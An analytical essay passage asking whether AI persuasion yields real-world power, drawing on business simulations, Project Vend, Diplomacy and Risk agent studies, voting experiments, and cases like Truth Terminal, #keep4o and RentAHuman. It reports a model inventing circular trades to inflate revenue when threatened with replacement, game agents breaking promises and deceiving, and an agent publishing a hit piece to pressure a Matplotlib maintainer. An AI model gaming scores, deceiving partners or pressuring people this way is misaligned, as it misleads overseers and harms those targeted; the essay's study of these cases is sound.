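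Simulated businesses are an obvious place for models to practise because they produce a score automatically and a model can repeat the same year as often as necessary. A 90-day run of CoffeeBench cost an average of $124 in fees for all six firms. But a model could learn to raise the score without running the business any better. Sugiura and colleagues showed how this could happen when they told both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at $1,000 a kilo, so each would record $30,000 in revenue without making any money from the trade. The trade went ahead in all three runs when another copy of Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro ran the rival firm, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time.

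The researchers had not trained Astra on this score, so a model trained on it might find such tricks more easily. One sentence in the instructions warning of an audit or forbidding fraud stopped the inflated trades, but a developer has to anticipate the trick to add such a sentence.

If an agent learned shopkeeping through such practice, its success would be weak evidence that textual knowledge brings wealth, because much of its skill would have come from trial and feedback. The source of the skill matters for the inference from persuasion to power, but it matters much less to anyone worried about the agent, because the agent would have the money however it learned to earn it.

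### A shop with real customers

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model chose stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees. People from Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and stocked the fridge.

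The shop lost money. Claude quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a while told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Conversation made things worse because the customers were good at persuading Claude. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude called this an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. This is a clear case of the knowing-doing gap outside a simulation.

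Researchers who study AI persuasion usually give the model a position to defend and nothing to lose. A shopkeeper has money that other people want, so it needs to resist persuasion as well as persuade. Claude did refuse employees' requests for instructions on making harmful substances, so it could say no to some requests. Anthropic suspects that training it to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to please customers. If so, some of the traits that make a model pleasant to talk to also make it worse at business. This counts against the idea that a single ability explains success in both persuasion and business, at least for models with this kind of training.

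Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The model could now see what it had paid for each item, compare prices in a web browser and keep customer records. Anthropic also made another copy of Claude its manager. The business expanded to New York and London, and losing weeks became rare.

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the model follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The manager was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic changed the model, its tools and its instructions during the same period, and customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals, so it's impossible to say how much each of these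 contributed.

The model still had trouble with people who wanted to trick it. It almost agreed to a contract for future delivery of onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. After someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Its customers and prospective employees meant no harm, unlike some of the people a real business attracts.

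The improvement in less than a year was nonetheless large, and better software or instructions could fix most of the failures in the first phase. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique on Union Street in San Francisco with an AI manager, a $100,000 budget and a three-year lease. The office shop, at least, still relied on people to approve each purchase, deliver the goods and put them on the shelves.

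### A robot dog and a beach ball

Moving goods with words is harder than buying them. A model can advise a person or write programs that control a machine, and Anthropic has tested both. In August 2025, it randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them experts in robotics, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch beach balls. *Project Fetch* (2025) found that the team with access to Claude took about half as long on average as the other team.

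By Anthropic's count, the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the team without it completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and detecting the ball, while the other team did better at some of the manual control. Each group had only one team, so a single talented programmer could have made much of the difference, but the result suggests that a model's advice can help beginners with a physical project.

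*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 programmed the robot by itself. According to AI Beat's *Project Fetch Phase Two* (2026), the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that every team had managed. Ten months earlier, the team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361, so the model alone was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude.

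So the missing steps are sometimes filled in before long. But the tasks that went so quickly mostly involved writing programs to connect to the robot's sensors, detect objects and move around, which is close to the software work that models do best. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Benzinga reported that it could get the robot into position to push the ball, but couldn't control the robot precisely enough to bring the ball back.

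## Coalitions and offices

Getting allies or an office mostly takes other people's agreement, which they usually give in words, whereas getting a ball back from across a room takes a body or a machine. The objection's second premise is that other routes to power need more than text. If that premise fails anywhere, it should fail here, because an agent looking for allies seems to need little besides text.

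However, not all political talk is persuasion. Some of it sets the terms on which people choose, and some works only when the right person says it.

### Winning a vote without changing anyone's mind

The American political scientist William Riker distinguished winning by rhetoric, which changes what people want, from winning by heresthetic, a word he made from the Greek for choosing. Someone using heresthetic arranges agendas, alternatives and votes so as to win even if nobody changes what they want. *Comment*, a response to one of Riker's essays, quotes his description of heresthetic as manipulating "the structure of tastes and alternatives within which decisions are made". Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who apply the idea to mergers of local councils, describe it as exploiting an audience's existing attitudes so that potential losers might win.

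Suppose a committee of three has to choose a treasurer from Ahmed, Beth and Carl.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Ahmed | Beth | Carl |
| Sam | Beth | Carl | Ahmed |
| Tess | Carl | Ahmed | Beth |

Ruth and Tess prefer Ahmed to Beth; Ruth and Sam prefer Beth to Carl; and Sam and Tess prefer Carl to Ahmed. Each candidate would therefore beat one rival two votes to one and lose to the other by the same margin.

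The committee's chair, who has no vote, holds one ballot between two of the three candidates for treasurer and a second between the winner and the third candidate. Ahmed would beat Beth, Beth would beat Carl, and Carl would beat Ahmed, so whoever the chair holds back until the second ballot becomes treasurer without anyone changing their mind.

A member who looks ahead can upset this plan. Suppose the chair wants Carl and starts with Ahmed against Beth. Ruth, who likes Carl least, knows that Ahmed would lose to him, so she votes for Beth even though she prefers Ahmed. Beth wins and then beats Carl. If all three members look ahead like this, a chair who wants Carl should hold Ahmed back for the second ballot. Sam, who likes Ahmed least, will then vote for Carl over Beth in the first ballot because he knows that Beth would lose to Ahmed.

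So the chair has to know what each member wants and how far ahead each will look. A model can learn the puzzle from a textbook, but it has to find out this committee's preferences some other way. In Moore and colleagues' game, o3 was bad at finding out such things.

Preferences don't always form a circle. If one candidate would beat each of the others, that candidate wins in any order, and the chair could prevent this only by keeping them off the ballot. Riker's best-known real example is also disputed. In 1956, the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help pay for new schools, and Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from New York, proposed denying the money to segregated ones. Riker argued that some Republicans who opposed the bill voted for Powell's amendment because they expected it to turn Southern Democrats against the bill. The amendment passed and the bill failed, but later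 political scientists have doubted that the bill would have passed without it.

### Why the chair's words count

The chair can set the order by saying "We'll start with Ahmed and Beth." If a visitor says the same thing, the committee can ignore it, because the visitor lacks the chair's standing, a recognised position that makes a person's words count in an institution.

The philosopher John Searle explained such positions in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Institutional facts, such as who is chair or what counts as money, exist only because people collectively accept them, whereas facts such as the height of a mountain don't depend on what anyone thinks. Searle's formula for institutional facts is "X counts as Y in context C". He imagined a tribe whose wall gradually crumbles to a line of stones. The stones can't physically stop anybody, but they can still keep people out if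 everyone treats them as a boundary. Similarly, a certain person counts as chair in this committee, so their announcement counts as setting the agenda. Members can accept this without liking the chair or agreeing with the order.

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Language and Symbolic Power* that authority comes to language from outside, as with the staff that speakers in Homer hold when they address an assembly. He criticised Austin for looking for the power of words in the words themselves. The criticism is a little unfair, because Austin insisted that the right person had to say the words in the right circumstances. But Bourdieu also argued that a group delegates authority to that person. Language models can imitate official prose very well, and an imitation may fool people for a while, but on Bourdieu's account it doesn't confer the office.

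Standing complicates the second premise because, for someone who holds an office, a ruling or an appointment can be a direct act. An AI that the committee accepted as chair could set the agenda as easily as it argues about housing. The further steps are mainly getting the office and sometimes getting people to carry out the officeholder's orders.

### Presidents and persuasion

Even presidents struggle to get people to carry out their orders. In *Presidential Power* (1960), the political scientist Richard Neustadt recounted Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would say "Do this! Do that!" as president and nothing would happen. Neustadt concluded that presidential power is the power to persuade. If he was right, a system that persuades better than anyone else ought to be good at governing.

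Neustadt used "persuasion" to mean something closer to bargaining than to eloquence. A president persuades members of Congress by convincing them that what he wants is in their own interest, and his office gives him many ways to make that true. He can veto their bills, appoint their allies and help or hurt their chances of re-election. They also consider whether he has kept his word and punished opponents in the past. Neustadt's theory therefore makes talk central to power, but people who already have power can make most of the strongest appeals.

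George Edwards, another political scientist, doubted that presidents persuade many people. In *On Deaf Ears* and *The Strategic President*, he found that presidents seldom move public opinion, even when they are good speakers and try hard. Ronald Reagan, whose admirers called him the Great Communicator, campaigned for years for aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua without winning majority support for it. Edwards argued that successful presidents recognise and use opportunities that already exist. On this view, Lyndon Johnson passed so many laws in 1965 mainly because the 1964 election had filled Congress with people who wanted to pass them.

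Edwards studied presidents who spoke to a distracted public while their opponents spoke too, so his evidence doesn't show how far an AI could move the same public in private conversations, although an AI would also have to get people to listen. It is better evidence about what political power normally consists of. If presidents can change so much without changing many minds, an AI that changes minds better than they do has improved on only part of what they do. And the skill Edwards thought most important, seeing which laws could pass this year, depends on facts about particular legislators that they may not have told anyone.

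### How Cicero won at Diplomacy

Researchers have tested AI's ability to win allies mostly in games, especially Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power on the eve of the First World War, compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate privately, then reveal their moves all at once, so anyone can break a promise. Because the players start roughly equal, they need allies to get ahead.

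In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a planning program that chose moves with a separate language model that wrote messages to match. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Journalists praised its negotiation and trickery.

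Wongkamjan and colleagues suspected that the planner contributed more to Cicero's success. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. This was partly because it had 99 of the 168 seats, which would have given it about 14 wins if every seat had had an equal chance. But Cicero also ended with more territory on average than people who played the same powers. As Austria, for example, it averaged 7.9 supply centres and people averaged 1.0.

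To measure persuasion, the researchers had players record their intended moves before each round of talks. A suggestion counted as successful if the other player then made the suggested move and had not already planned to. Cicero won most of the games, although it succeeded in only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people, compared with 21.1% when people tried to persuade each other.

In another 180 games, the researchers had Cicero play itself, allowing only three of the seven copies to send messages. Sending meaningful messages gained a player at most 0.2 more supply centres than sending random ones from old games, a difference that could easily be chance, whereas playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

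These methods probably missed some persuasion, because the software that analysed the messages made mistakes, detected only agreements about particular moves, and could not recognise an alliance built gradually over a long conversation. Cicero's language model was also tiny by current standards, so its 10.9% can't be used to estimate how well newer models persuade. The more lasting result is that a good enough planner could win at Diplomacy, a game known for negotiation, without negotiating well.

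Diplomacy players can also communicate through their moves. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version that forbids messages, players infer one another's intentions from their moves alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects expert players' observations about Diplodocus, Meta's program for this version. Diplodocus often gave up areas that people would have thought vital and pushed into others that were easier to defend. In one game, it moved early into an Austrian home territory, which people would usually take as an act of war.

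### Whether talk helps newer models

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training, but in some experiments they have done worse when allowed to talk. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 ended with much less territory when its games included negotiation, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. Keeping up with so many messages may have disrupted o1's planning.

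In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models play as France against six copies of a small model. With messages allowed, o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, a difference that was probably due to chance. Without messages, it scored 3.1 points more. The other players liked o3 much better than Kimi-K2, and the researchers suggest that this held o3 back because it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, a model can be good at making friends without being good at using those friendships to win.

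Better instructions about moves, however, could help a great deal. When Duffy and colleagues told a small model to attack more and hold its position less, it went from winning 3 games out of 10 to winning 9. The samples are small, but eloquence probably could not have helped it much more.

The best evidence that talk helps a player win comes from a different game. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, simplified the board game Risk to make alliances matter more and spatial reasoning less. Four players each try to conquer two secretly assigned regions. They can negotiate in private, send troops to help one another, and break any agreement. Across a mixed group of models, a player won 22.2% of games when it could negotiate normally, but only 12.3% when the researchers barred it from negotiating and let its three opponents continue.

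Talk was clearly valuable in this game, which is unsurprising because its designers built the game around it. In Diplomacy, the moves are difficult enough that a better planner can make up for weaker negotiating. Both results make sense if talk matters most when players are otherwise evenly matched. We don't know which game a political party or a parliament resembles more. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) also points out that research on models in Diplomacy has often focused on who wins and neglected the negotiations.

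O'Neill and colleagues also had 40 students and academics play 82 games against three models at a time. The people won 41.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, but the difference is not reliable. So a current model can do about as well as an educated amateur at a game of shifting alliances. Gemini negotiated differently, though. It accepted 80% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56% for people, and promised troops to opponents about eight times as often per deal.

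Talk can help even more when players mainly need to coordinate. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in four simple two-player games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. The models switched between their two possible actions 63.8% of the time without cheap talk and 18.9% of the time with it, and they earned more when they could talk. An organisation whose members want the same thing might benefit similarly from an agent that helps them settle on a plan, though rivals for the same office have less to agree on.

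### Who controls the ballot

Riker's committee had a chair who understood the members. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gave a language model a similar position. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group and tried to win as many points as possible for that group. The second representative could request a plan, but only the first could put one to a vote. A plan passed only if all three voted for it. In one game, the choices were as follows.

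| Plan | First group (chose the ballot) | Second group (made the request) | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Plan the second representative requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the first representative offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The first representative proposed the plan that would have given its own group 77 points and the second group less than it already had. The second representative voted no, so the first group got 41 points when it could have had 57.

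Across 60 such games, the second representative always asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. The first representative had the same information about payoffs and a reminder that it needed three votes, but it put such a plan to the vote in only six games. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, it put one to the vote in 31. Every plan that benefited all three groups passed.

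These results show that control of the ballot can make a good proposal useless, but they are not a fair test of argument, because the second representative could only name a plan, not explain why the first should want it. A persuasive model might have pointed out the obvious problem with the 77-point plan. Still, the first representative regularly proposed plans that were bound to fail, even though it had the chair's power, knew the voting rule and could see everyone's payoffs.

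The voting rule mattered too. If two votes had been enough, the first representative's plan would have passed and its group would have received all 77 points. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali found that in games with conflicting interests, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at some group's expense. Only two passed when the vote had to be unanimous, and both benefited everyone.

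Elections among AI agents also depend on more than speeches. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a choice between contributing tokens to a shared pool and keeping them. A manager could punish and reward the others. Every five rounds, the agents made campaign speeches, offered each other private deals and voted for a manager. When all five agents were copies of the same model, the first elected manager won all 27 later elections. In groups that mixed different models, the manager lost only 4 of 48 elections.

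The managers won without convincing everyone, because the other agents divided their votes among several challengers and the rules gave the job to whoever had the most votes. With five voters, a manager could stay in office with two votes if the other three each went to a different challenger. A run-off between the top two might have produced a different result even with the same speeches.

Some managers didn't need to say much once they had the job, either. Grok 3 sent about one private message for every 43 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent, but its groups did nearly as well because it punished agents who contributed too little. Without a manager, Grok had contributed to the pool only 16% of the time. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times, so small differences between models mean little, and the models are no longer the newest. But the rules gave managers the power to punish, and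 the other agents couldn't have gained it by talking.

### Something to offer

In *LLM Economist* (2025), a simulation of tax policy, three AI workers repeatedly elected one of themselves to set taxes. Each candidate published its reasoning and its tax plan before the vote. Two of the workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. The third could have argued that this was unfair, but the other two held a majority and benefited from the arrangement. It would probably have had to offer one of them a better deal to break up their alliance.

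Talk often fails to produce agreement when there is no deal that both sides want. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a two-player war game in which models sent each other 1,804 free-form messages. Opponents accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. They had little reason to accept peace, because it ended the game in a draw worth one point, while a victory was worth three. A player that thought it had more than a one-in-three chance of winning could expect more points if it kept fighting. A more appealing proposal would have changed that calculation only if it changed the player's estimate of its chances.

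Players in O'Neill and colleagues' game could send one another troops, which gave them something useful to trade. Agents told to seek more of this support received almost twice as many promises of it per deal, and their share of wins rose from 22.2% to 30.9%. Telling agents to drive harder bargains raised their share of wins by the same amount. A few lines of instructions were thus enough to fix some of the agents' weakness in bargaining, though they were helped by playing against other models, which agreed to nearly everything.

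### Promises others can rely on

Most coalitions involve an exchange over time. One member votes for another today in return for a post next month, so each has to trust the other's promises. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare four models' promises in the game Diplomacy with their next moves. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They broke 10% to 30% of promises to stay neutral, but 66% to 76% of promises to support another player's units. GPT-4o's judgements were only moderately consistent when repeated, so the exact rates are uncertain.

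In Seyedin and colleagues' elections, agents traded votes for rewards, but only 18% of the exchanges that the researchers could trace from start to finish went as agreed. The voter broke 39% of the deals and the manager broke 33%. Paying managers a salary led more models to offer such deals, but a candidate can't count on voters who may accept the promise and then vote for someone else.

Breaking promises can help an agent win, at least for a while. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to deceive when necessary, the agents did so in 83% of negotiations, up from 21%, and won 32.7% of games. But no agent held a deception from one game against another agent in the next. Members of a party committee meet the same people for years and warn their friends about those who deceive them, so deception that would win a single game could end a career there. The study doesn't show what would happen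 to a deceptive agent with a lasting reputation.

However, people may distrust an agent even if it is honest. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Yet the researchers detected fewer broken commitments from Cicero than from human players. People also lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to one another, perhaps because they thought it would not hold a grudge. They knew beforehand that some opponents were machines, and they became quite good at telling which. To gain human allies, an AI may therefore have to overcome distrust that has little to do with how it behaves.

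### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure a real organisation, the Matplotlib project, whose largely volunteer maintainers look after a free program library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how the agent, using an account called crabby-rathbun, submitted code for a minor speed improvement, a task the project had marked as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, recognised the code as AI-generated and rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

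404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh rejected its code because "AI agents aren't welcome contributors", not because anything was wrong with it. In the same post, the agent accused him of gatekeeping.

The agent's anonymous operator later said that he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had given the agent a personality file that called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right. His account is hard to check, but Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post by itself.

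The agent's post apparently persuaded a good many strangers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. His estimate is only an impression, and people who comment on such disputes are hardly representative.

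It did not change the project's decision. Matplotlib's policy required a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. After further discussion, they also decided that the improvement was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having. Shambaugh wrote that they would not have merged the code anyway.

Because the code had this second problem, we can't tell whether the maintainers would have resisted pressure to accept a better contribution. Publicly attacking a volunteer was also unlikely to persuade him, and a polite agent with a record of useful work might have had more success. But only the maintainers had the authority to accept the code, however many supporters the agent had.

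On Searle's account, nothing about a machine prevents a group from giving it standing. Matplotlib's maintainers could agree to treat an agent as a contributor, and an agent could try to persuade them to do so. Persuasion can therefore help an AI gain recognition, provided that the AI persuades the people who can grant it, who in this case included Shambaugh.

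## Whether tools and persuaded people supply the missing steps

An AI that can't sign a lease or carry boxes into a warehouse doesn't need to if software or people will do it instead. This suggests two replies to the objection's second premise, that other routes to power need more than text. One is that so much of modern life is conducted through text that sending a payment instruction is as direct an act as making an argument. The other is that persuasion doesn't have to resemble those routes if an AI can use it to recruit people to take them, since a persuaded person has hands, money and a legal identity.

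### Commands that software carries out

When a bank's computers receive a valid instruction to pay £500, they move the money and the sender has nothing left to do. The instruction is therefore a direct act, like an argument put to an attentive reader. The same is true of a command that deletes a file, and of some online forms.

But the instruction has to be valid. The bank's computers check for a password and enough money in the account, and a request without them fails, however well it is written. The password gives the sender authority, roughly as standing does for the chair of a committee.

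An AI agent that wants to rent a warehouse could first hire someone nearby to photograph it. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes how an agent's software can search for workers there, book them and manage the job. The median listing offered $25 per worker. The site holds the payment in escrow until the job is complete.

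| Step | What the agent can do with text | What else the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Send requests with a digital key | An account, and a key that the site has issued |
| Finding a worker | Search profiles by skill, location and price | Nothing |
| Booking | Send the offer and the instructions | A worker who accepts |
| Putting money in escrow | Order the payment | Money, usually in an account that a person or company opened after an identity check |
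| Taking the photographs | Answer the worker's questions | Someone who travels to the warehouse, and perhaps someone to let them in |
| Checking the work | Compare the photographs with the instructions | Genuine photographs of the right building |
| Paying | Approve the release of the money | Nothing more from the agent |
| Settling a dispute | Write a complaint or draft a legal claim | A person or company that can sue, and a court |

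Once the agent has access and the money is in escrow, it can search for a worker and release the payment using only text. Someone else has to provide the access and the money, but only once. An operator who opens an account and deposits $1,000 has funded 40 jobs at $25 each, so the reply is fairly strong for small purchases.

It is weaker for larger commitments. An agent cheated out of $25 can hire someone else, but a landlord granting a three-year lease will want a tenant he can sue. US state legislatures have begun to debate whether an AI can own property, sue or be sued. *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes efforts to deny AI systems human-like rights.

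Even where software commands supply the missing steps, they add little support to the inference from persuasion to power. A bank's computers process a valid payment regardless of how well the sender writes. The agent needs to send the right commands in the right order without letting errors build up. A record of winning arguments is very weak evidence of that ability, and simulated shops test it far better.

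### Recruiting people

Recruitment is a better reply because it makes persuasion useful. A persuaded person could supply almost everything in the last column of the table, including the bank account, the trip to the warehouse and the lawsuit.

People have already given AI systems money, campaigned for them and worked for them. These cases support the inference only if the AI was pursuing those results, rather than just benefiting from other people's plans. Otherwise, its knowledge of power did not bring them about. So it matters who planned and who acted in each case.

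### Truth Terminal and the $50,000

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with its own account on the social network X, where it posted crude jokes and philosophical musings. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that he built it from an open Llama model and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus.

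In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had been chatting with the bot, asked whether it would accept a grant. The Daily Dot reports that the account replied by requesting a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed and sent about 0.87 bitcoin, then worth around $50,000.

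Andreessen offered the grant himself, although it looked as if a chatbot had talked him into giving it money. The journalist Burt Helm writes that Andreessen found the account when it had only a few dozen followers and apparently wanted to help fund Ayrey's project. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* goes further, arguing that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey and that both men enjoyed playing along with the story that the machine was independent.

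Ayrey also had a large part in what the bot posted. He told CIP that he selects among the continuations the model generates and steers it towards the more novel ones. The model may have written the list of requests, but we can't tell how much of its apparent sense of purpose came from Ayrey's choices. In a post that IQ.wiki quotes, Ayrey said he also managed the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. The Daily Dot found it unclear whether the bot had any contact with the wallet.

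The much larger sums came from a cryptocurrency called GOAT, which appeared that October. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, call the bot autonomous and say that the grant sparked its ambition to launch a token. But *Permissionless Funding*, from International Business Times, reports that the bot's account described a plan for a token before Andreessen sent the money. The bot did not carry out this plan. An anonymous developer created GOAT, the bot's account endorsed it, and traders drove up the price. According to IQ.wiki, the bot's wallet at one point held more than $832,000 worth of GOAT, though selling it all at once would probably have lowered the price.

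Ayrey planned and ran the project, while Andreessen, the developer and the traders supplied the money and the coin. The bot produced requests for money, but there is no good evidence that it followed them up. The best evidence of recruitment concerns Ayrey himself, who told CIP that the bot's humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. But he had built the bot and had his own reasons to want it to succeed. He also said he was unsure whether the agent in this story was the model, the ideas it spread or the bot he helped to steer.

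### The campaign to restore GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described "a series of apologies, and a strategic retreat".

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X from 381 accounts during the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and about 13% described relying on it, mostly for work. Many users also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice.

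The evidence suggests that users organised the #keep4o campaign. If GPT-4o had organised it, it would be a remarkable case of an AI using people to avoid a shutdown. A press release from the #keep4o community describes research projects that the movement launched and an archive of more than 1,070 testimonials that one advocate collected. GPT-4o may have helped some users write their appeals, but it would have helped them write almost anything. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI even had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5.

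The model doesn't need a plan to be likeable either. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on users' short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). Training of this kind can produce a model that people will defend, without the model or its developers intending it.

The campaign's later failure shows how much depended on OpenAI. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it went ahead despite the campaign. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts over eight months, found that posting peaked around the retirement, above its level the previous August. Fortune (2026) reports that during Altman's appearance on a live podcast before the retirement, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in.

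OpenAI (2026) gave different reasons for its two decisions. It had restored GPT-4o after some paying subscribers said they needed more time to change how they worked and preferred the model's warmth. By 2026, it said, newer models offered more of that warmth, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The campaigners' devotion to the model gave them no more power over OpenAI than other customers had. They could complain and cancel their subscriptions, but they had no say in the decision.

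### Agents that hire people

An agent with money can hire helpers without persuading anyone. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026) reports RentAHuman's claim that more than 776,000 people had signed up. Even in the site's first weeks, Mehta and Deshkumar counted 50,953 applications for 303 listings.

It is much less clear how many of the employers were AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings had come through channels meant for programs and the rest through the ordinary website. The number posted by AI agents may be lower than 99, because a person can use a program to post a listing, or higher, because a program can operate a web browser. The site labeled nearly all the employers as human, including those that used the program channels, so its labels were little help.

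Later figures are inconclusive. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Labels identified the employer as human in 676 listings and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 displayed names. If the labels were as unreliable as in February, agents may have posted more. But heise online's *Rent a human* points out that people write requests too, and some look like jokes meant to feed the hype.

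A few listings do look like an agent seeking help with its own task. An account named "Cursor Agent" posted parts of a larger job, and another, "Clawdia", requested an urgent delivery. Mehta and Deshkumar could not rule out a human operator behind either account. Even if agents wrote these listings, someone had probably given them the goal, since according to JURIST, an agent on the site usually works for the company or developer who connected it.

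Of the three cases, this comes closest to an AI pursuing a result through other people. The operator normally sets the goal, the agent may choose the worker and write the instructions, and the worker acts. Public listings don't show how much of the planning an agent did, and they provide little evidence of whether it got the result it sought. In February, 37 of the 303 listings were marked as completed, but 35 of those listed no hired worker. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid.

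The market may still be young. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to repeat the early measurements on other sites and at other times. That may take a while, because YeckehZaare checked two rival sites in August and found no open listings on one and four on the other.

### What it takes to direct helpers

Hiring someone to photograph a warehouse saves the agent a trip, but the agent then has to choose a reliable person, explain what to photograph, check the result and pay. Checking is especially hard for an agent that can't visit the building. In YeckehZaare's sample, 37.1% of listings asked for photographic proof, 30.9% for proof of identity, and 19.4% for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. Each check is another chance for the agent to make a mistake, such as accepting a picture of the building next door.

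Close supervision can also drive helpers away. In *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, Wilkins quotes a worker who had put up with micromanagement before but said his AI employer's "incessant messages" gave him "the ick". Workers want pay, pleasant conditions and perhaps a good story to tell, none of which guarantees that they will do what the agent needs.

People who believe in an AI may be more committed than people who work for pay, but they aren't necessarily easier to direct. *We were asked to represent a sentient AI* (Cripps, May 2026) describes an enquiry to a law firm from someone who claimed to act for a sentient AI and wanted the firm to defend it against its creator. The firm says the enquiry followed an article by one of its partners about the rights such machines might deserve, so the article may have influenced the person as much as the AI did. A human supporter can approach a lawyer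 and pay the fees, but a court would still have to accept that the AI could be a party to a case.

### Whether persuasion depends on having something to give

Another, more basic doubt about recruitment is that people often do what others ask because of what those others can give them. An employer can offer a salary, a friend can return a favour, and a salesman can provide a car. If much of persuasion works this way, an AI without resources will struggle to persuade people to take on much expense, effort or risk, so it could not rely on persuasion to get its first resources.

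This would help explain why AI has won signatures and small donations in experiments but not large sacrifices. It also fits RentAHuman, where agents that can pay get plenty of applicants.

But an AI that owns nothing can still have something to offer. Good advice is worth money, and a system that could run a company better than its managers would have something valuable to trade. GPT-4o gave its users company and help with their work, and Truth Terminal amused a man who could easily spare $50,000. This suggests that an AI without resources can still recruit some people, but that the help it receives will depend on what it can provide. GPT-4o's supporters were campaigning to keep something they enjoyed, and we don't know how many would have given up their savings for a goal of the model's that they didn't share.

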